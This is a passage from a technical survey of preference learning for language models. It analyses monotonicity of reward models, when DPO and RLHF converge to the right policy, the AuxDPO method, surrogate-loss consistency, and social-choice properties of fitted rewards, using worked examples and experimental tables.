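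The stricter condition has a practical benefit. In the earlier example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had first features of 1, 2 and 0. If we drop the second feature, which training never used, and subtract 1 from each value, the features become 0, 1 and $-1$. This shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the model makes the same predictions and learns the same weight from any data. By the paper's result for single features, the new embedding is good and the old one is not. After the annotator reports that $a$ beats $b$, the score of $a$ stays at 0 instead of falling. But when the weight reaches $-3$, the score of $c$ is 3, and a softmax still generates $c$ 95% of the time.

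A change that makes no difference to users can thus make an embedding good. The requirement for diffusion embeddings is harder to satisfy this way. It rules out the shifted version because $b$ and $c$ have a negative inner product.

### A private feature for each item

Private features can also repair an embedding that fails. If $a$ and $b$ each get one of size $q$, their features become $(1,0,q,0)$ and $(2,0,0,q)$. The inner product of $a$ with itself rises from 1 to $1+q^2$, while its inner product with $b$ remains 2. A gradient step on "$a$ beats $b$" no longer lowers the score of $a$ once $1+q^2\ge 2$, which requires $q\ge 1$. The exact condition for two items gives the same threshold for the fully fitted model. At this size the embedding is also a diffusion embedding, even with the third item $c$ included, so annotators may compare all three items in any combination.

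The repair does nothing for a reworded version of $a$. Let $a'$ have the same shared features, $(1,0)$, and a private feature of its own. With all scores starting at zero and a step size of 0.1, one step on "$a$ beats $b$" has these effects:

| Size $q$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $a'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
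| 3 | +0.40 | −0.55 | −0.05 |

The score of $a'$ falls by the same amount whatever the value of $q$, because training changes that score only through the shared features, which still lower it. This is a serious weakness for a language model, since users are far more likely to see a paraphrase of a training response than its exact wording.

The private features may also have to be very large. Suppose there are $n$ answers like $a$, and annotators have compared them with one another so often that their scores move together. The private features then average out across the group and add only $q^2/n$ to its coupling with itself. The condition becomes $1+q^2/n\ge 2$, so $q$ must be at least $\sqrt n$. With 100 such answers, $q$ must be at least 10. At $q=10$, each answer's coupling with itself is 101 and its coupling with a new answer of the same kind is 1, so the new answer receives about 1%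 of what the model learns about an old one.

Fageot and colleagues prove more generally that, for any embedding and any given Laplacian, making the private features large enough relative to the shared ones restores individual monotonicity. The proof keeps the private features at size 1 and shrinks the shared features. The couplings at the minimum then approach those of a table and, once they are close enough, also have max-diagonal dominance. The sufficient size in the theorem increases with the number of items and the strength of the shared features. It also depends on which comparisons annotators have made, so a $q$ chosen in advance may be too small for the data that arrive.

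### How often it works and what it gains

To see how common good embeddings are, Fageot and colleagues drew features at random from a normal distribution, for 2 to 15 items and 1 to 15 features. Good embeddings were rare when items far outnumbered features, and became more common as the number of features per item grew. By their theorem, two random items with a single feature form a good embedding half the time, when their values have opposite signs. Three or more items with a single feature never do, because two of them always share a sign. In the simulations, adding a private feature of size 1 to each item made good embeddings notably more common.

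They also measured accuracy on artificial data, for which they knew the true scores. To compute the error, they centered the estimated and true scores, then divided the squared distance between them by the squared size of the true scores. A model that gives every item the same score has an error of 1.

In one experiment with 25 items and 500 comparisons, Fageot and colleagues varied the number of features and used 100 random seeds. A table did well with few features, and a model with only the shared features did well with many. A model that combined the two had the lowest error. In another experiment, with 20 items in 10 categories, they compared a table with a model that had both category and private features. The model with features needed far fewer comparisons to reach the same error. Its advantage was largest when data were scarce, as one would expect, since a table learns each item's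 score directly with enough data.

These experiments favor the combined model because Fageot and colleagues generated the true scores from the same kind of model, with the same features. A developer with real data has to guess which features matter, and the experiments don't measure how much a wrong guess would hurt the results. The experiment with random features also gives little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity, because private features of size 1 don't guarantee that a random embedding is good. Only the category experiment tests accuracy in a model that the theorem covers.

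The theorem does not extend to a neural network that learns its features, because $G$ then changes during training. A developer could satisfy the assumption of linear scores by freezing a language model and training only the final linear layer of a reward model. But the frozen features would also have to form a diffusion embedding over all the responses of interest, and nobody designed them to do so. Fageot and colleagues report no experiments on language models, and Bareilles and colleagues consider individual monotonicity highly unlikely for these models.

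### Networks that are monotone in an input

Engineers can already build neural networks with a different kind of monotonicity, in which the output never falls when a chosen input rises. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that should favor the product with more reviews when two products are otherwise identical. Three common designs guarantee this monotonicity for every input, even those far from the training data.

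The oldest method, from the early 1990s, allows no negative weights. If each layer adds up its inputs with non-negative weights and then applies a function that never decreases, raising an input never lowers the output. But common activation functions such as $\max(0,x)$ are convex, meaning that they never bend downwards, and a network that combines them in this way is convex too. It therefore cannot represent diminishing returns, where the tenth review matters less than the first. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarizes a remedy by Runje and Shankaranarayana, who add altered versions of the activation functions so that the network can approximate any continuous monotone function.

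A lattice is a lookup table that stores output values at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves that the output increases with an input everywhere exactly when the stored values increase between neighboring grid points in that direction. Training therefore has to satisfy a set of simple inequalities, but their number grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two grid points per input, $D$ inputs need $2^D$ stored values and up to $D\,2^{D-1}$ inequalities, which for 20 inputs is about a million values and up to ten million inequalities. Deep lattice networks combine lattices with other layers that preserve monotonicity, such as the linear layers with non-negative weights in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025).

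Nolte and colleagues start from a network $g$ whose slope in each input always lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and add a linear term for the set $S$ of inputs that should be monotone:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda\sum_{i\in S} x_i .$$

The slope of $f$ in each of those inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$, so $f$ never decreases as any of them increases. The bound on $g$ has to apply to each of its slopes separately. If it applied to the Euclidean length of the gradient, two slopes of $g$ could not both be $-\lambda$, so $f$ could never be flat in two inputs at once. If the slopes of $f$ in two inputs were equal, neither could fall below about $0.29\lambda$.

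Nolte and colleagues enforce the bound by limiting the norms of the weight matrices. They also replace the usual activation functions, which would make the network's slopes too small, with one that sorts small groups of numbers. The design can approximate every monotone function whose slopes stay within the bound, and a developer can raise the bound by increasing $\lambda$. The LHCb experiment at CERN uses the design to choose which particle collisions to record.

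These designs constrain how the output changes with the input while the parameters stay fixed. A new comparison changes the parameters, so none of the designs makes a model monotone in its feedback. For example, a lattice with one input $x$ and stored values $u_0$ at $x=0$ and $u_1$ at $x=1$ has the output $(1-x)\,u_0 + x\,u_1$, which is a linear model with features $(1-x,\,x)$. Let $a$ have $x=0.4$ and $b$ have $x=0$, and let both stored values start at zero. An annotator prefers $a$, in agreement with the constraint that a higher $x$ is better. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the stored values to $-0.02$ and $0.02$, so the lattice is still monotone in $x$. But the score of $a$ falls to $-0.004$, because the inner product of its feature vector with itself (0.52) is smaller than the inner product with the feature vector of $b$ (0.6).

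A table, by contrast, is monotone in its feedback, but its scores need not increase with the number of reviews or any other property of the items.

The two kinds of monotonicity are the same when the feedback is itself an input. If a network takes a product's count of favorable reviews as an input and the product's score never falls as that count rises, another favorable review cannot lower the score. The guarantee ends when the developer retrains the network with the new review in the data.

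## Consistency: whether enough preference data leads to the right policy

Preference training is statistically consistent if enough data leads to the right policy. If annotators' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, the right policy is the one that maximizes the RLHF objective for $r^*$. With unlimited comparisons, both RLHF and DPO reach this policy for a tabular model, but when the model shares parameters across inputs, DPO can converge to a policy worse than the one it started from.

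### Why a table reaches the right policy

For a single prompt and any policy $\pi$, expanding the definitions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,r^* - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The normalizing sum $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence on the right-hand side is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the right policy is $\pi^*$.

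RLHF starts by fitting a reward model. If $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p$, the average Bradley–Terry loss on that pair is lowest when the model predicts exactly $p$. A table of rewards can match these probabilities for all pairs, and only $r^*$ plus a constant does so. The constant changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$, so the second stage returns $\pi^*$ if the policy can be any distribution.

DPO applies the same loss to the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A policy stored as a table can make $\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)$ equal $r^*(a)-r^*(b)$ for every pair. Then $\hat r = r^* + c$ for some constant $c$, so $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r^*+c)/\beta}$. Because probabilities sum to one, $c=-\beta\log Z$ and the policy is again $\pi^*$.

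The proof also requires that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability and that comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. The two methods agree even on a finite dataset, as long as the Bradley–Terry loss on that dataset has a minimum, because the same substitution turns one solution into the other.

The consistency argument uses the assumption of a tabular policy when it has the policy's implicit reward match $r^*$ on all pairs at once. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ "for some model" $\pi$, but a network may be unable to represent that model. For a given reward, the set of available policies only has to contain $\pi^*$, but only an unrestricted set contains it for every possible reward.

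Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires $\pi^*$ to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The proof for a tabular policy does not need this condition. Suppose the reference model makes $b$ ten times as likely as $a$, the true reward of $a$ is higher by 1, and $\beta=1$. Then $\pi^*$ makes $a$ only 0.27 times as likely as $b$, and a tabular policy trained with DPO converges to the same ratio. Yang and colleagues are right that DPO can leave a model favoring the worse response, but in this case RLHF does so too, because both methods keep the policy close to the reference model.

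### A projection weighted by the data

With shared parameters, the policy can express only some implicit rewards. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$, and let $n_{ab}$ be the number of times annotators compared $a$ with $b$. Gopalan and colleagues show that, with the sampling noise averaged out, DPO finds

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{ab}\big).$$

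Here $p^*_{ab}$ is the true probability that $a$ beats $b$, and $p^{\,r}_{ab}$ is the probability under the reward $r$. The result holds because the average loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that does not depend on the policy.

DPO thus projects the true reward onto the set $\mathcal{R}$, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts determine how much each error matters. The econometrician Halbert White analyzed maximum likelihood under this kind of misspecification in 1982. The estimate still converges, but to the closest available distribution, and which one is closest depends on how the data were sampled.

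Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has a single parameter $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{(e^{t},\ e^{-t},\ 1)}{e^{t}+e^{-t}+1}.$$

The reference model has $t=0$ and gives each response a probability of one third. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $(\beta t,\,-\beta t,\,0)$. Because $t$ has opposite signs in the first two rewards, any change that raises the probability of one of those responses lowers the probability of the other.

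Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The true gap between them is 1 and the policy's gap is $\beta t$, so DPO sets $\beta t\approx 1$, or $t\approx 0.1$ when $\beta=10$. The comparisons correctly show that response 1 is better than response 3, but the policy can make response 1 more likely relative to response 3 only by making response 2, the best response, less likely. The probability of response 2 falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968.

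With equal counts for the three pairs, $t$ moves the other way. The divergence between two Bradley–Terry probabilities is roughly proportional to the squared difference between their score gaps. Writing $u=\beta t$, DPO therefore approximately minimizes

$$(u-1)^2 + (2u+1)^2 + (u+2)^2,$$

where the terms stand for the pairs 1–3, 1–2 and 3–2. The minimum is at $u=-0.5$, or $t=-0.05$. The exact loss gives $t=-0.043$. The table compares these results with the best policy of this form for the RLHF objective and with the unrestricted optimum $\pi^*$, all for $\beta=10$.

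| Policy | $t$ | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.018 |
| Unrestricted optimum | – | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 1.067 |

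If the other two pairs have equal counts, DPO moves in the wrong direction once pair 1–3 makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimizer would help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and an optimizer that finds the global minimum. Poor coverage, which earlier work blamed for failures of DPO, is not the cause either, since the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. The failure also goes further than likelihood displacement, because the best response's probability falls relative to both of the others.

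Sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model does help. Each pair then appears in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that model, and when $\beta$ is large and the reward differences are small, DPO's projection has the same solution as the RLHF objective. This is why equal counts work well in the example, where the reference model is uniform. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets, whose responses may come from other models. For that case, the paper recommends first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data.

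### What two-stage RLHF still guarantees

Suppose the reward model has learned $r^*$ exactly, up to a constant for each prompt, and policy training finds the best policy that the network can represent. Keeping the reference model is always an option, and its divergence from itself is zero. The trained policy must therefore score at least as well on the RLHF objective, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}}\, r^* \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, r^* + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

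The expected reward cannot fall, however few parameters the policy has. DPO loses this guarantee in the example. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so answers to some prompts may still get worse.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. If the learned reward is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the true expected reward can fall by up to $2\varepsilon$. This error bound has to hold for the responses the new policy generates, which may be unlike any that annotators saw. Policy optimization may also fail to find the best available policy.

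The guarantee comes from a reward model that can express the true reward. Splitting training into two stages isn't enough. If the reward model in the example could express only rewards of the form $(u,-u,0)$, it would learn the same wrong values as DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out who wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization:

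| | Reward model can express $r^*$ | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express $\pi^*$ | Both methods reach $\pi^*$ | DPO reaches $\pi^*$, RLHF may not |
| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may win; they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

In this analysis, sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model narrows the gap between DPO and RLHF but does not always close it.

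Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on a dataset about harmful answers. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with an online version of DPO, which collects comparisons of new responses during training. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak.

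For language models, a weak policy may be a more common problem than a weak reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token according to the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce them. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is therefore harder to represent than the reward, and that this explains why developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy.

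DPO may also need more data than reward learning, even when both models can express the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends mainly on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, reward learning can reach a squared error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1000$, DPO's rate is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. However, reaching the lower rate requires a search over sets of features that is generally impractical. An efficient alternative has an error bound of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, but the lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, and in that range the alternative's bound is no better than $d/n$. The evidence for a practical advantage is therefore mostly experimental. With between 1,000 and 9,000 training comparisons, reward learning did better than DPO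 as the data became scarcer.

### AuxDPO: a temporary table beside the network

Gopalan and colleagues try to reach the RLHF solution without training a separate reward model. Their method, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same restricted policy. When $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays near the reference model, adding $\delta(y)$ to the reward of each response $y$ changes nothing if

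$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] = 0,$$

with the average also taken over prompts. Such a $\delta$ is the part of the reward that the policy's parameters cannot act on.

AuxDPO gives every response in the training data its own $\delta$ and trains these numbers together with the policy. The loss for a comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)+\delta(a)-\delta(b)\big),$$

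plus a penalty for breaking the condition above. Without that condition, the $\delta$ values could fit every comparison by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. After training, the developer keeps only the policy. AuxDPO thus places a small table beside the network, much like the private features in the monotone linear model, and then throws the table away.

In the three-response example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at $t=0$ are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition says that the first two responses must have the same $\delta$. The true reward then splits in only one way, up to constants:

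$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) + (1.5,\ 1.5,\ 0).$$

The first part is the policy's implicit reward, so $\beta t=-0.5$ whatever the counts are, provided some comparisons involve response 2. If annotators compared only responses 1 and 3, the $\delta$ values could account for the whole preference and $t$ would be undetermined.

Gopalan and colleagues ran this example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other pairs. Their results match $\beta=1$. DPO lowered the expected reward from 1 to 0.895, while AuxDPO raised it to 1.199. The exact RLHF solution at this $\beta$ has $t\approx -1$ and an expected reward of about 1.42, so AuxDPO achieved less than half of the RLHF solution's gain. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the RLHF solution only for large $\beta$.

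They also trained three language models and tested whether each one gave preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. The tests used RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions where the correct answer served as the preferred response. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model before training. The first pair of columns is for models trained on data from the same benchmark as the test, and the second pair is for models trained on UltraFeedback.

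| Model and test | Same source, DPO | Same source, AuxDPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
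| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every row. It also helped when Llama-3.1-8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the same data.

These gains are large, but the theorem may not explain them. An eight-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than a batch has responses, so the responses' gradients are almost certainly linearly independent. In that case, only $\delta=0$ satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation enforces the condition only loosely, within each batch, and adds a small term that rewards nonzero $\delta$. The experiments therefore tested a looser method than the one in the theorem. They also compared AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, but not with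 two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is meant to reach.

AuxDPO's main drawback is its memory use, because it must compute the reference model's gradients for the responses in each batch. For the eight-billion-parameter model, memory use on most of the eight GPUs rose from about 29 to 82 GiB. The $\delta$ values take up little memory, but they need their own learning rate, a cap and two penalty weights.

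### Losses that are consistent only over all functions

Restricted models also cause trouble outside DPO. Developers often want a model that ranks responses correctly, but the number of ranking errors is hard to minimize directly because it jumps when scores cross. They instead minimize a smooth surrogate such as the Bradley–Terry loss. Classical theorems show that, for many surrogates, reaching the lowest possible loss also gives the lowest possible error. But these theorems assume the model can be any function, and *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that they provide no information about a restricted set of functions.

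For the three-response policy, minimizing the DPO surrogate loss can cause more ranking errors than necessary. Suppose 60% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs has 20%. The loss is lowest at a negative $t$, which ranks the responses 2, 3, 1 and gets only the pair 1–3 wrong. A positive $t$ ranks them 1, 3, 2 and gets the other two pairs wrong, but these make up only 40% of the data. The negative $t$ still gives the better policy, because larger reward differences count for more in the loss. Ranking accuracy on a preference dataset is therefore an unreliable guide to expected reward.

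Long and Servedio showed in 2013 that such failures can occur without misspecification. They constructed classification problems that a linear model could solve perfectly. Training the model with a surrogate that is consistent over all functions left its error rate above a fixed level, while training it with an inconsistent surrogate brought the error down to zero.

H-consistency bounds are an attempt to state what a surrogate guarantees for a particular set of models $H$. They have the form

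$$E(h) - E^*_H + M_H \;\le\; \Gamma\big(L(h) - L^*_H + M^L_H\big).$$

Here $E(h)$ is the error of model $h$, $L(h)$ is its surrogate loss, and a star marks the best value within $H$. $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The gap $M^L_H$ is the lowest loss that one model can achieve across all inputs, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable if a different model could be chosen for each input. $M_H$ is the same gap for the error. For a table fitted to Bradley–Terry data, both gaps are zero, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the error. In the three-response example, the same $t$ applies to all three pairs, so $M^L_H$ is positive and the bound allows ranking errors even when the loss is at its minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves such bounds for several types of model, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

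Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, under certain conditions, no useful bound exists for the usual preference losses. The main condition is that, for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a pair of responses whose scores no model in $H$ can separate by more than $\varepsilon$. On such a pair, a model that gives every response a score of zero has almost the lowest possible loss but does not rank the better response higher.

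They say that neural networks naturally meet this condition, but that is true only if the weights are limited in size. Otherwise, if a network can rank a pair correctly, doubling its output weights doubles the gap. The theorem also describes a worst case in which all the data compare nearly indistinguishable responses, and ranking those in the wrong order usually does little harm. As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong train the model to favor the preferred response by a margin that grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. Their method won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

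### Whether large networks are nearly tables

A natural objection to Gopalan and colleagues' example is that it has one parameter for three responses, while a language model has billions of parameters for perhaps a few hundred thousand comparisons. Yang and colleagues assume that a policy can come close to the target on every pair in the dataset, and they expect the error to be small for networks with more parameters than data. Linear algebra supports this expectation, because if the gradients of the training responses are linearly independent, a small change in the parameters can produce any desired combination of small changes in their implicit rewards, as in a tabular policy.

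This reply is a reason to think the example's failure is less likely on the training data, at least when developers train all the parameters. The reply is weaker for LoRA and other methods that train only a small part of the network. In experiments by Gopalan and colleagues, AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO when only the last block, or a small LoRA module inside it, was trainable.

But a network resembles a table only while the data are few relative to its parameters, and consistency is about what happens with unlimited data. The proof for a table needs many judgments of each pair to estimate the probability that $a$ beats $b$, but preference datasets often contain only one. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately then learns that one label instead of the probability. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity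 and even preferred responses often end up with almost no probability. To estimate probabilities from single judgments, a model has to pool information across similar pairs. It then no longer fits each pair separately, so it can be misspecified again.

The reply also does not establish how the model will behave on unseen prompts. Because of path dependence, two networks that fit the training comparisons equally well can answer new prompts differently.

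In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit rewards with ordinary reward models. The two can share the same data, loss and underlying model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. Yet the implicit rewards tended to generalize worse, especially to data unlike the training set, because they relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens. This favors two-stage RLHF on new prompts, although its guarantee still depends on how accurate the reward model is on those prompts.

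DPO affected Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy very differently on familiar and unfamiliar data. Training on part of RewardBench 2 raised it by 55% on the rest, while training on UltraFeedback lowered it by 8% on the same benchmark.

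## Respecting unanimous and majority preferences

The consistency results assume that annotators share one true reward and that their disagreements are noise. When people disagree because they value different things, the data have no single correct answer to reveal. A reward model still gives each response one score, so fitting it combines the conflicting preferences somehow, whether or not the developer has thought about how. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, supplies two basic tests for the result:

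- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences between pairs form a ranking, the scores give that ranking.

With complete data, a table fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss always satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate majority preferences. A model with shared parameters can fail on both, so sharing parameters causes only the loss of Pareto optimality.

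### What a table does with disagreement

Suppose every voter compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and let $P(y\succ z)$ be the fraction who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the minimum of a table's loss, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

The right side times the number of voters is the Borda count of $y$, the number of times a voter prefers $y$ to another response. If we add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to the left side for $y$ itself, it becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A higher Borda count therefore means a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A Gaussian prior on the scores adds another term that increases with $r(y)$, so it leaves the order unchanged.

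Pareto optimality follows from the Borda count. If every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, then each voter who ranks $b$ above a third response also ranks $a$ above that response. Each voter also ranks $a$ above $b$, so $a$ has the higher Borda count.

Majority consistency can fail with five voters. Three rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$, and two rank them $b$, $c$, $a$. The majority ranking, taken pair by pair, is $a$, $b$, $c$, but the Borda counts are 6 for $a$, 7 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. The fitted scores are about 0, 0.31 and −1.24, so the model predicts that $b$ beats $a$ 58% of the time, although only 40% of the voters prefer $b$ to $a$. RLHF can enlarge this lead. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy generates $b$ 95% of the time.

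Whether this is a fault is debatable. Two of the five voters put $a$ last, while nobody puts $b$ last. The Borda count favors responses that most people find acceptable, and critics object that this rewards blandness. The Borda count's dependence on which responses are in the data is harder to defend. If a developer adds a paraphrase of $a$ that every voter ranks just below $a$, the counts become 11 for $a$ and 9 for $b$, and $a$ wins. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the data is partly an accident of sampling.

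Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. As Halpern and colleagues note, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, $a$ beats two responses, $b$ one and $c$ none, so the fit recovers the majority ranking. A table trained this way passes both tests, but a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

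### Linear social choice

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the scores must come from shared features. In its model, called linear social choice, the voters and the learner all use linear models with the same features. Each voter ranks responses using their own weights, and the learner must produce one list of weights $\theta$ for everyone.

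If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings. Ge and colleagues therefore require majority consistency only when some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. Pareto optimality needs no such exception, because any single voter's weights respect every unanimous preference.

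Yet the usual training methods can fail to find those weights. Ge and colleagues prove that minimizing a loss violates both properties on some datasets if the loss meets two conditions. The first is that some gap gives a lower loss than a gap of zero. The second is that the loss is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the gap favors the wrong response more. The Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss used in SLiC both meet these conditions.

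The responses and voters below come from a version of their construction. Two voters have weights $(1,1)$ and one has $(-1,0)$. The training data include the voters' comparisons of $a$, $b$ and $c$, but none involving $u$.

| Response | Features | Score for the two voters | Score for the third voter | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2,1)$ | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $b$ | $(1,1)$ | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
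| $c$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | $(-1,2)$ | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The features of $a$, $b$ and $c$ do not lie on one line, so the linear model can fit any gaps between these three responses, and it learns the same gaps as a table would. The two gaps are equal, so the weights must be $(0.47, 0)$. These weights rank $u$ below $c$, although all three voters prefer $u$ to $c$.

This violation involves a response outside the data. To produce one inside the data, the construction adds a slightly displaced copy of each response. The copy of $c$ is moved in a direction that all voters favor, such as towards $u$, so every voter prefers it to $c$. But the two are so similar that their comparison hardly changes the loss for any reasonable weights. The learned weights therefore stay close to $(0.47,0)$ and rank the copy below $c$. This also breaks majority consistency, because the two voters who agree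 form a majority and their own weights produce the majority ranking.

### Why the loss sacrifices a unanimous preference

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example with only one voter. In one version, the voter's weights are $(0.5, 1)$ and the features are $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.1,0.1)$, so the voter ranks $a$ first, $c$ second and $b$ last. The learned weights must have length 1.

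Two of the three comparisons involve $a$, which is far from the other responses, and a large first weight reduces the loss on both. The comparison of $c$ with $b$ has a loss of about 0.7 whatever the weights are, because their features differ by only $(-0.1,0.1)$. The total loss is lowest, at 1.34, when the weights are about $(0.998, 0.055)$. These weights give $c$ a score of −0.09, below $b$'s. The voter's own weights, rescaled to length 1, rank all three responses correctly but have a total loss of 1.68.

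The limit on length forces training to trade off how well it fits different comparisons. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on this trade-off. Without the limit, the voter's own weights could grow until the loss was close to zero.

Disagreement creates a similar limit even when nobody imposes one. If some voters prefer $a$ to $b$ and others prefer $b$ to $a$, the loss on a gap of $t$ contains both $\log(1+e^{-t})$ and $\log(1+e^{t})$, so a large gap in either direction makes the loss large. Regularizers, including the Gaussian prior used to guarantee monotonicity, set a limit explicitly. A table remains Pareto optimal with such a prior, as the Borda argument shows, because the score of $c$ can change without affecting the score of $a$.

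### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward does not solve the problem if the developer fixes the model's size in advance and the data can be arbitrary. They prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both properties, even with two features and three voters who all have linear preferences.

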